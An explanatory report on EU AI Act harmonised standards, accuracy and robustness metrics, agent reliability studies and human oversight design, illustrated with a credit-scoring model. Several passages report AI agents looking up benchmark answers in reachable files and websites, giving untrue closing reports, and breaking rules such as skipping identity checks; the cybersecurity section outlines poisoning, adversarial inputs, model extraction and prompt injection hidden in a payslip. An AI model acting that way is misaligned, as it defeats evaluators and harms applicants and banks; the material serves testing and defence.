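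The gap in standards affects some providers more than others. The provider of a credit-scoring model has more to write and less certainty about the result, but it can still assess itself. A provider of biometric software can't, and must go to a notified body. Makers of some regulated products must do the same. Certain product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they apply harmonised standards, but the amended Act allows this for products containing high-risk AI only if standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's technical requirements. At the end of 2026, no standards or specifications covered them all.

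### The standards in December 2026

EN 18286 is the only standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act. The others are at very different stages, as the table shows.

| Standard | Subject | Article | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft submitted for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft submitted for enquiry in May 2026 |
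| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Stage unconfirmed |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft published in September 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | 15 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | 15 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12 | Final draft in 2026 |

The two enquiry drafts from May are CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, gives the dates for human oversight on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, and has similar pages for accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 is also working on datasets, bias, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

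The numbering of EN 18229 is confusing because JTC 21 has divided the standard more than once. Of the two original parts, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, as a page of the Serbian standards institute ISS still shows, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. In March 2026, ISS listed a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. There are now five parts, one for each subject, so a reference to "prEN 18229-1" in a 2025 document may be to a text about human oversight.

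The enquiry on EN 18286 began on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and the citation took effect just under a year later. If other standards take as long, the Commission could cite those on risk management and logging in spring 2027. Those on accuracy and robustness would have to reach enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be ready for 2 December 2027, and DIN lists no draft of either. One standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and JTC 21 can reuse material from the old Part 2, but providers of scoring models should probably plan to show accuracy and robustness without a harmonised standard.

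### Why the dates moved

The same delays led the EU to postpone the rules. The main requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council said that the standards, other guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were all late. They judged that without a postponement, companies' costs would have risen by more than was justified. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

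The new dates do not depend on progress with the standards. The amendment urges the Commission to have standards, common specifications or guidance ready in time, but the requirements will apply on 2 December 2027 even if none are ready.

The amendment barely changed the technical requirements. Articles 9 and 12 to 15, on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, are unchanged. The documentation and quality management rules became somewhat lighter for smaller companies. The data rules in Article 10 are substantively the same, but a provision on sensitive data moved to a new Article 4a and now covers more organisations. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could process data such as ethnicity to detect bias. A bank that buys a scoring model may now do so too, provided that this is strictly necessary to find bias that could harm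 people or lead to unlawful discrimination, that no other data would suffice, and that the bank deletes the sensitive data afterwards.

The requirements may change more for regulated products. The amendment moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission will add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives at least equal protection and can therefore limit the AI Act's requirements.

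### The dispute over who writes the standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to standards. If a future standard specifies how to measure accuracy for a credit-scoring model, or how much worse the model may perform for one group than for another, most providers will treat the standard as law. A committee of people who work for companies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups will have written it, and the committee's meetings and papers are closed to the public.

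The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to this way of making rules before the AI Act took effect. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) called for laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation, and for a special check that new laws do not delegate lawmaking to those bodies. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, had criticised the Commission for handing public policy on AI to a private body and had put civil society's share of JTC 21's members at 9%.

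The group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to have consultants name their clients. The group argues that if the finished standards are law, their drafting should be open too, and it cites two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public interest requires access to them.

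The European Commission replied in February 2026 that the judgments do not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It added that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It said that it supervises the work through seven officials who follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude engineers from the companies that build AI systems.

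In an annex to that reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and to efforts that they said went beyond their usual practice, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. However, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), coordinated by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

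The Commission and the complainant also disagree about the makeup of the experts. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is consistent with the 9% figure, which is for civil society alone. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, so the complainant wants them to name their clients. The Commission cannot settle the question from the membership list, because the list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

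In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to drafting documents. According to the summary of her 25 November decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. She made the request public on 27 November in a news release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission's arguments date from February, so they do not answer her suggestions.

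The Commission has a good case against importing its conflict-of-interest rules, since a robustness standard written without anyone who builds AI systems would probably be a bad one. But publishing the experts' employers would exclude nobody. The Commission also points out that drafts are not yet law, which is a reason it may refuse access but doesn't show whether secrecy does any good. By the time the public can read a draft at the enquiry stage, the committee has already made most of its choices. JTC 21 opened its current projects on accuracy and robustness only in August, so more openness could still make a difference to choices that directly affect which applicants a model may wrongly reject.

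## How reliability is measured

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page contains no numerical threshold, so the provider of a credit-scoring model, for example, has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate. The provider must also state the model's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards on accuracy and robustness to spell out the article's requirements.

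Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other software interact with it. The system must also withstand attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but providers cannot count on having them in time. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

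Like ISO/IEC 42001, Article 15 covers too many kinds of AI system for one threshold to suit them all. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes general standards to describe test methods and the form of the evidence, and sector-specific standards to set the thresholds. This is sensible, but it does not yet help the provider of a credit-scoring model. The planned accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, will not be specific to any sector, according to its entry on StandICT.eu, a website about digital standards.

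### From intended purpose to threshold

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from those conditions. The provider can derive all three from the intended purpose. Suppose a credit-scoring model is meant to help banks in one country decide on consumer loans of up to €20,000. The provider might define a default as a payment more than 90 days late within two years of the loan. The model can then err by passing an applicant who later defaults or rejecting one who would have repaid, and the provider needs a metric for each error.

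To set the thresholds, the provider can run the new model and the one it will replace on the same past borrowers. If the old model would have turned down 4% of those who repaid, a new model that turns down 6% is hard to defend unless it also identifies many more defaults. The provider should record this reasoning, because an assessor cannot judge whether a threshold is sensible from the number alone.

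The test set should resemble the applicants the banks will see, and it should include enough people from any group for which the model might work badly. This is difficult in credit scoring because a bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the test set contains few of the applicants the model is most likely to reject. The bank can partly correct this by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally turn down and recording whether they repay.

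### Precision, recall and calibration

Suppose the provider tests the model on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted, and the model flags 600 people as likely to default.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,200 | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model was right about 300 defaulters and 9,200 people who repaid, so its accuracy is 95%. A model that flagged nobody would also be right 95% of the time. When one outcome is rare, accuracy alone gives almost no information about whether a model can recognise it.

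Other metrics separate the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged people who defaulted, here 300 out of 600, or 50%. Recall is the share of defaulters whom the model flagged, 300 out of 500, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-defaulters whom the model flagged, 300 out of 9,500, or about 3.2%. The bank's losses depend mostly on recall, while applicants who would have repaid care about the false positive rate. Flagging more people raises both. A provider that promises to reject no more than 8% of self-employed people who repaid is setting a maximum false positive rate for one group.

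These metrics treat the score as a yes or no. If a bank also uses the score to set interest rates, the estimated probabilities have to be right. A model is well calibrated if about 4% of the borrowers it gives a 4% chance of default do default. If 7% of them default, the bank is charging them too little, even though the model may still rank borrowers in the correct order.

ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, describes how to measure the performance of models that sort cases into classes, such as likely and unlikely defaulters. It gives providers and assessors a common method, which makes results easier to compare, but it does not set a threshold for lending.

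### How much a test result proves

If a model gives the right answer in 950 of 1,000 test cases, its measured accuracy is 95%, but another 1,000 cases would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval, here about 93.5% to 96.2%, expresses this uncertainty. If the provider repeated the test many times with new cases and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. With 95 correct answers out of 100, the measured accuracy would be the same, but the interval would be wider, from about 89% to 98%.

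The uncertainty matters most for small groups. Suppose the test set contains 400 self-employed people who repaid, and the model rejects 28 of them. This 7% rate meets the provider's limit of 8%, but the confidence interval runs from about 4.9% to 9.9%, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. To put the whole interval below 8% at the same measured rate, the provider would need nearly 3,000 such people. An assessor should check whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of the interval, and whether the provider decided this before the test. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that standards require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics.

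Rare failures take even more testing. Suppose the provider runs a system 300 times without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The provider can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A bank that processes 200,000 applications a year could still have almost 2,000 failures. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of runs without failure, so a provider that claims fewer than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 faultless runs.

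All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent random draws from the cases the system will handle in use. If the provider tested a million applicants but all were salaried, the interval would be very narrow, but the figure would be of no use for self-employed applicants.

### Testing robustness

In a robustness test, the tester changes the conditions that the developers expected. ISO (2025) circulated a draft method for this, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3. Before the test, the tester lists the disturbances the system is likely to meet and how strong they could be, and sets a threshold for each. The tester then applies them one at a time where possible, followed by meaningful combinations.

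Altered inputs are the easiest disturbance to produce. The tester takes a few thousand applications and changes each in a way that should not matter, for example by misspelling the employer's name or rounding the income to the nearest ten euros. The result is the share of applications for which the decision changes. Because the test only compares the model's decisions before and after the change, it does not require knowing who repaid, and it can include the refused applicants who are missing from the accuracy test.

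Shifted data come from a different population or period than the training data. Suppose a model is right for 96% of employees and 86% of self-employed applicants. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, its overall accuracy is 95%. If a bank uses the model in a region where four in ten are self-employed, overall accuracy falls to 92%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged. The tester can also use data from a recession, when people with the same income and debts repay less often. The ISO draft measures the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions, and counts the system as robust if the drop is below the threshold. A small drop alone doesn't show that a model performs well, because performance that is barely better than chance has little room to fall.

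Testers check how a system handles component failure by switching a component off. If the connection to the credit bureau breaks, for example, the model might treat every applicant as free of debt. Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans. A simple plan would be to send applications to a loan officer until the data return, and the tester would then have to measure how reliably the system detects the fault. A second model is less useful as a backup if it resembles the first. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would underestimate how often both fail.

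A deliberate attacker searches for the disturbance that does the most damage. A tester can use a neural network's own mathematics to find the smallest change in an input that alters the output. The ISO draft measures resistance to attack by the share of cases the model gets wrong when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount.

The draft is the third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which developers can sometimes use to prove that no input change within a given range will alter the output. Such a proof is stronger than any number of test cases, but it may not be feasible for a complicated property or a large network. Statistical tests can cover far more situations but may still miss an important one. Many credit-scoring models are not neural networks, so their providers can borrow the methods but cannot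 simply claim to follow the series.

### What prEN 18282 adds on attacks

The cybersecurity part of Article 15 has its own draft standard, prEN 18282. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists it as submitted for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC built the draft around the five threats named in Article 15. The examples in the table are for a credit-scoring model.

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
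| Data poisoning | Someone slips false repayment records into the training data |
| Model poisoning | The provider builds on a ready-made model that someone has tampered with |
| Adversarial examples | Applicants learn which small changes turn a refusal into an approval |
| Confidentiality attacks | A competitor reconstructs the model from its scores |
| Model flaws | An attacker exploits a weakness in the model itself |

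For each threat, the draft has measures to prevent and detect attacks, respond to them, resolve the damage and control later effects. It also covers threats to generative models, such as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will later read. A loan applicant could try this with a payslip if the bank used a language model to process documents.

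The draft sets requirements for tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, and for red-team tests, in which specialists play the attacker. It also covers acceptance criteria and the events that make retesting necessary. The tester has to consider how much the attacker knows. A model that resists an ordinary applicant, who can only guess and try again, may fail within minutes against someone with a copy of the model, who can calculate the most effective change to an application.

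If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is realistic in a young field, but an assessor will have to judge many of these justifications without agreed criteria. The draft also leaves out ordinary IT security. A provider could follow it completely and still run the model on a server whose password has been stolen, so the assessor needs evidence of both compliance with the draft and ordinary IT security.

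The calculation for 300 faultless runs does not apply to an attack test that finds no failures, because attackers look for a case that fails rather than drawing one at random. This is a much bigger problem for security tools, where attacks are rare and false alarms are common.

### Systems that act over many steps

A credit-scoring model produces one number per applicant, while an AI agent, usually built on a large language model, carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. A bank might use an agent to collect an applicant's missing documents, compare them with its records and update the loan file. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time. An agent may also take different steps each time and fail at a task it has completed before.

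Researchers run the same task repeatedly and measure pass^k, the probability that an AI agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If the agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 43%. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Because it rises with every extra attempt, it is useful for finding out whether an agent can do a task at all, but not whether it can do so reliably.

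An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will complete a task eight times in a row only 43% of the time. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth has the same 90% average, but it will complete 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which succeeded at retail customer-service tasks 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on eight in a row. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been only about 2%, so it must have been very dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

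Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how to avoid this mistake. The tester estimates pass^k for each task separately, then averages the estimates. The estimate for a task is the share of all possible sets of k recorded runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeded in nine of ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight of them, and nine of those leave out the failure. The estimate is therefore 20%, well below the 43% that comes from treating the observed 90% as the true success rate. Ten runs are too few to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row with much confidence.

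Counting repeated runs as additional tasks understates the margin of error. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was about 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but the correct margin for performance on tasks of this kind was about 14 points. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the agent does on those 20 tasks, but testers need to add tasks to learn how it does on others.

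### What tests of agents found in 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study. It tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in the original τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

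The researchers used twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They define safety as how often an agent breaks its rules and how bad the consequences are. The table shows six of the metrics, with results from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Metric | How the researchers measured it | Range across the 15 agents |
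|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Ran each task five times | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Fault robustness | Made tools fail with a probability of 20% | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Reworded each task in five ways | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Calibration | Compared the agent's stated confidence with its success rate | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Discrimination | Checked whether confidence was higher for successes than for failures | 0.54 to 0.75 |
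| Compliance | Had a language model look for broken rules in the records | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The agents coped better with broken tools than with a reworded request, the opposite of what one would expect from ordinary software. Calibration had improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA had not noticeably improved. The difference matters to anyone who wants to check only some of an agent's work. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help a bank choose which loan files to check. The most accurate agent in the study got 80% of tasks correct but scored 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

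Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability score ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from how they built the score. They measure robustness by dividing accuracy under a disturbance by accuracy without it, so the weakest agent got 0.92 because it had little accuracy to lose. It also got 0.80 for outcome consistency, because failing every time counts as consistent. The separate metrics are therefore more useful than the overall score, and a score of 0.69 does not mean that an agent is reliable 69% of the time.

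The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks with one software setup for each, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken rules. AI companies have since released stronger models. The methods should stay useful longer than the scores, but the consistency formula had to be corrected. Outside readers found an error in its first version, which gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. Assessors should ask for the results of the individual runs so that they can recalculate the scores if a formula turns out to be wrong.

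Severity should be measured separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. Two agents may both complete 80% of their tasks, but one misfiles documents when it fails and the other deletes them. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity and leave safety out of the overall score. They also count violations that happen to do no harm. An agent that skips an identity check does no harm if the caller is the real account holder, but the next caller might be a thief. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

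*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents that operate a computer through its screen fail at tasks they can do. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Removing the randomness from how the model chooses its words helped two of three other models and made the third worse. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all of three runs rose from 45% to 58%. A tester who writes unusually careful instructions will therefore get better results than staff who write ordinary ones.

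A benchmark pass may also overstate an agent's reliability. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 passes by five agents on a benchmark of professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's grading program gave the same result again, whether the agent had worked out the answer itself, whether its closing report was true, and whether the result held over five runs. Only 19 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes did. The other passes were not all wrong or dishonest, because a pass also failed if the researchers could not rerun the grading. Still, a bank that buys an agent based on a single benchmark score should ask for the records behind that score.

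### What can invalidate a test result

A test result is misleading if the test data leaked into training, because the model may have memorized the answers. The developers of a credit-scoring model can search for applicants who appear in both the training and test data. Checking for leaks is much harder with a general-purpose language model, because its developer may have trained it on web pages that contain the test, and a company that builds a product on the model usually cannot inspect the training data.

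An agent can also find the answers during the test. Rabanser and colleagues found that in their own setup, the file with each GAIA task also contained the correct answer, in a folder the agent could open. Some folder names revealed the benchmark, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers removed the answers from the files, renamed the folders and blocked the websites. The safest remedy is to write new test cases after the developer finishes training the model and to keep them private.

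Monitoring can reveal that test cases leaked into a model's training data, even if nobody noticed before release. If the model was right 95% of the time in the test but 85% of the time in its first months at the bank, a leak is one possible explanation. The monitoring team can investigate by giving the model newly written cases that resemble the old test. If it does much worse on these than on the old cases, the old ones were probably in its training data.

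Drift is a change in the conditions of use. Sometimes the applicants change, for example because a bank starts advertising to students. The monitoring team can notice this within days by comparing new applications with the training data. Sometimes the applicants look the same but repay less often because interest rates or rents have risen. This shows up only when people miss payments, which may take a year or more, so the team should also watch for early signs such as a late first instalment. Under the ISO draft, the organisation regularly collects data from actual use and applies the same thresholds as in the original test, and it does this more often for riskier systems.

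Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A credit-scoring model that refuses most young applicants will receive few records of young people who repaid, and may then approve even fewer of them. The ISO draft requires tests of such a system on both old and new data, which would show whether it had lost an earlier ability. Testing on past borrowers will not break the loop, because their data also lacks the missing repayment records. Lending to a random sample of applicants who would normally be refused is more useful, because it can supply those records.

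Pan and colleagues add that a count of incidents is not a failure rate. If complaints about a bank's model rise from 20 to 30 a month, the model may have become worse. But if the bank also received twice as many applications, the complaint rate has fallen. The bank therefore has to log how often it used the model as well as what went wrong.

An update to an AI system can invalidate a test result even if nothing in the outside world has changed. Many products use a general-purpose model run by another company, which may replace the model without telling its customers. The product's name and version number stay the same, but the test report no longer describes the system in use. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expired when the model, its data sources or its tools change. A provider can reduce the risk by fixing the model version in the contract, requiring notice of changes and logging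 which version produced each output.

A provider can also rerun a fixed set of cases every day. One changed answer proves little, since Rabanser and colleagues saw results vary between identical runs even with the models' randomness setting at zero. But repeating the same cases makes a real change easier to detect. Suppose a model got 950 of 1,000 cases right last week and 930 this week. A difference of this size could be chance if the cases changed between weeks. But rerunning the same cases might show that 30 answers went from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 tests.

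An update can raise a model's average success rate but make it worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 104 banking-support tasks before and after additional training. Its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but it did worse on 28 tasks. Some of these declines were probably due to chance, since fewer than half of all the changes were statistically significant. A bank that relied on the model for one of those 28 tasks would still want to know about the decline before the new version went live.

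Providers cannot practically repeat every test after every change. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers decide in advance what to monitor continuously, what to test at intervals and which changes will require a full reassessment. An assessor can then check the change log against this plan for updates that should have led to new tests but did not.

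## How human oversight is designed and tested

When a model gets worse between two tests, the people who work with its outputs have the first chance to notice. The AI Act requires providers to equip these people for oversight and deployers to choose suitable people for it. An assessor can check most of these requirements from documents, but needs a test to find out whether the overseers catch errors.

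### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the provider must enable them to do.

| The overseer must be able to | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Knows that the model ranks self-employed applicants less well, and notices a jump in refusals |
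| Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that people tend to accept a precise-looking score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Reads a score as a 6% chance of default, not as a verdict |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approves an applicant despite a low score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Takes the model out of use while applications wait in a queue |

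Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build in measures such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as requiring a second signature on large loans.

The Act requires only that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. A loan officer can explain the bias in a training course and still approve forty scores that afternoon without reading the files. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, goes further than the Act by listing the "prevention" of automation bias.

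Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), an analysis of penalties and human oversight, points out. It doesn't normally require a person to approve each decision or even to be present. The exception is remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

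Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to VDE's summary, a bank that deploys a model must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also follow the provider's instructions, carry out the specified oversight measures, make sure the input data suit the model's purpose, and suspend use if a risk or malfunction appears.

Assessors can check competence and training through records, but authority is harder to verify. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited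 overrides. An assessor who read only the job descriptions would have concluded that the advisers had authority. Interviews and a count of overrides in each office would have been more informative.

Oversight is also difficult to assess because duties are divided between the provider and the bank. The provider assesses the oversight measures in its technical documentation before any bank uses the model. Automation bias arises later, at the bank, and depends on workload, targets and managers. The bank can observe these conditions, but it usually can't redesign the screen on which its officers read the score. An assessor therefore needs evidence from both the provider and the bank.

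### Approval, monitoring and later review

People can oversee a system before, during or after it acts, but sources define the usual names for these arrangements differently. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses "on the loop" to mean review after the system has acted. An assessor should ignore the label and ask when a person can still change the result.

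Some systems require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. AESIA usually recommends this for high-risk uses, even if there are many decisions, and gives the example of a doctor who validates each insulin dose before the patient's pump delivers it. The drawback is time. Suppose a bank receives 600 loan applications a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes. An officer who spends seven hours a day on reviews can complete 28, so the bank needs about 22 officers. If it has six, each application gets about four minutes. An assessor can calculate this before opening any files, and if officers have only four minutes per application, their approvals are probably a formality.

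Monitoring takes fewer people, but they have to stay alert for something that rarely happens. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to keep the driver attentive. Alerts about unusual cases help, but a system can only flag cases that it classifies as unusual. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

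In later review, a person examines decisions that have already taken effect, often only a sample of them. Suppose a fault affects 1% of a bank's 10,000 refusals, and an officer reviews 200 chosen at random. The sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 100 affected applicants, so the officer will probably discover the fault if it is recognisable. But the sample will include only about two of them, so the bank then has to find the other 98, some of whom may already have lost the house they wanted to buy. The EDPS recommends representative samples, with more reviews where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

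### The draft standard prEN 18229-3

The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, so its requirements may change and following it gives no presumption of conformity. DIN published it on 7 August 2026, in an edition dated September, and took comments until 7 October. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3* page describes it as being for all sectors, and mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is for sale, but DIN publishes its table of contents.

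The draft ties oversight to risk management, starting with identifying risk scenarios and then covering the reaction timeframe and the choice of measures. Suppose the model loses its credit-bureau data and starts approving almost everyone. An analyst who checks the approval rate every afternoon can stop the loans if the bank pays them out the next morning, but will be too late if it pays them out within ten minutes.

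One clause concerns cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A filter that blocks suspicious card payments in a fraction of a second is one example. People can set its limits in advance and unblock customers afterwards, but they can't approve each block. Security tools that act at machine speed raise the same problem. Another clause covers overload and conflict. A bank could prepare for overload by deciding which alerts its staff should handle first and what the system should do with any they don't get to.

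The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no category for approval of each output. It comes closest to this in its clauses on remote biometric identification, which cover reviewers' competence and independence and technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications.

The draft has a clause on the limits of residual risk for measures the deployer carries out. Without such a limit, a provider could leave a serious fault in its model and write in the risk file that the bank's staff will catch it.

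The draft covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it, which goes further than the wording of Article 14. If this clause stays in the final text and the Commission cites the standard, providers that follow it will need evidence about how overseers behave, and covering automation bias in training material will no longer be enough.

The draft treats disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state as separate functions. A loan officer could disregard a score by deciding without it, override a refusal before the letter goes out, or reverse a refusal by reopening an application the bank has already turned down. In a safe state, the model might stop scoring while applications wait for an officer. Each function needs its own test. For the move to a safe state, a tester could stop the model while it is processing 50 applications, then check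 that the bank has lost none of them and sent no refusal letters.

ISO/IEC is also developing an international document, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42105. The draft went to a twelve-week ballot on 24 November 2025. It applies to all types of organisations and to an AI system's whole life cycle, and it extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an existing specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Like ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessments, it only gives guidance.

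### When review makes results worse

Suppose a credit-scoring model gets 10% of its decisions wrong and loan officers review every decision. The officers correct 40% of the wrong decisions but also change 5% of the right ones. For 1,000 applications, they correct 40 wrong decisions and change 45 right ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 105.

| Model's decision | Number | Changed by officers | Wrong after review |
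|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Right | 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 85 | 105 |

The final error rate is 10.5%, slightly higher than it would have been without review, even though the officers caught four in ten errors and the bank paid for 1,000 reviews.

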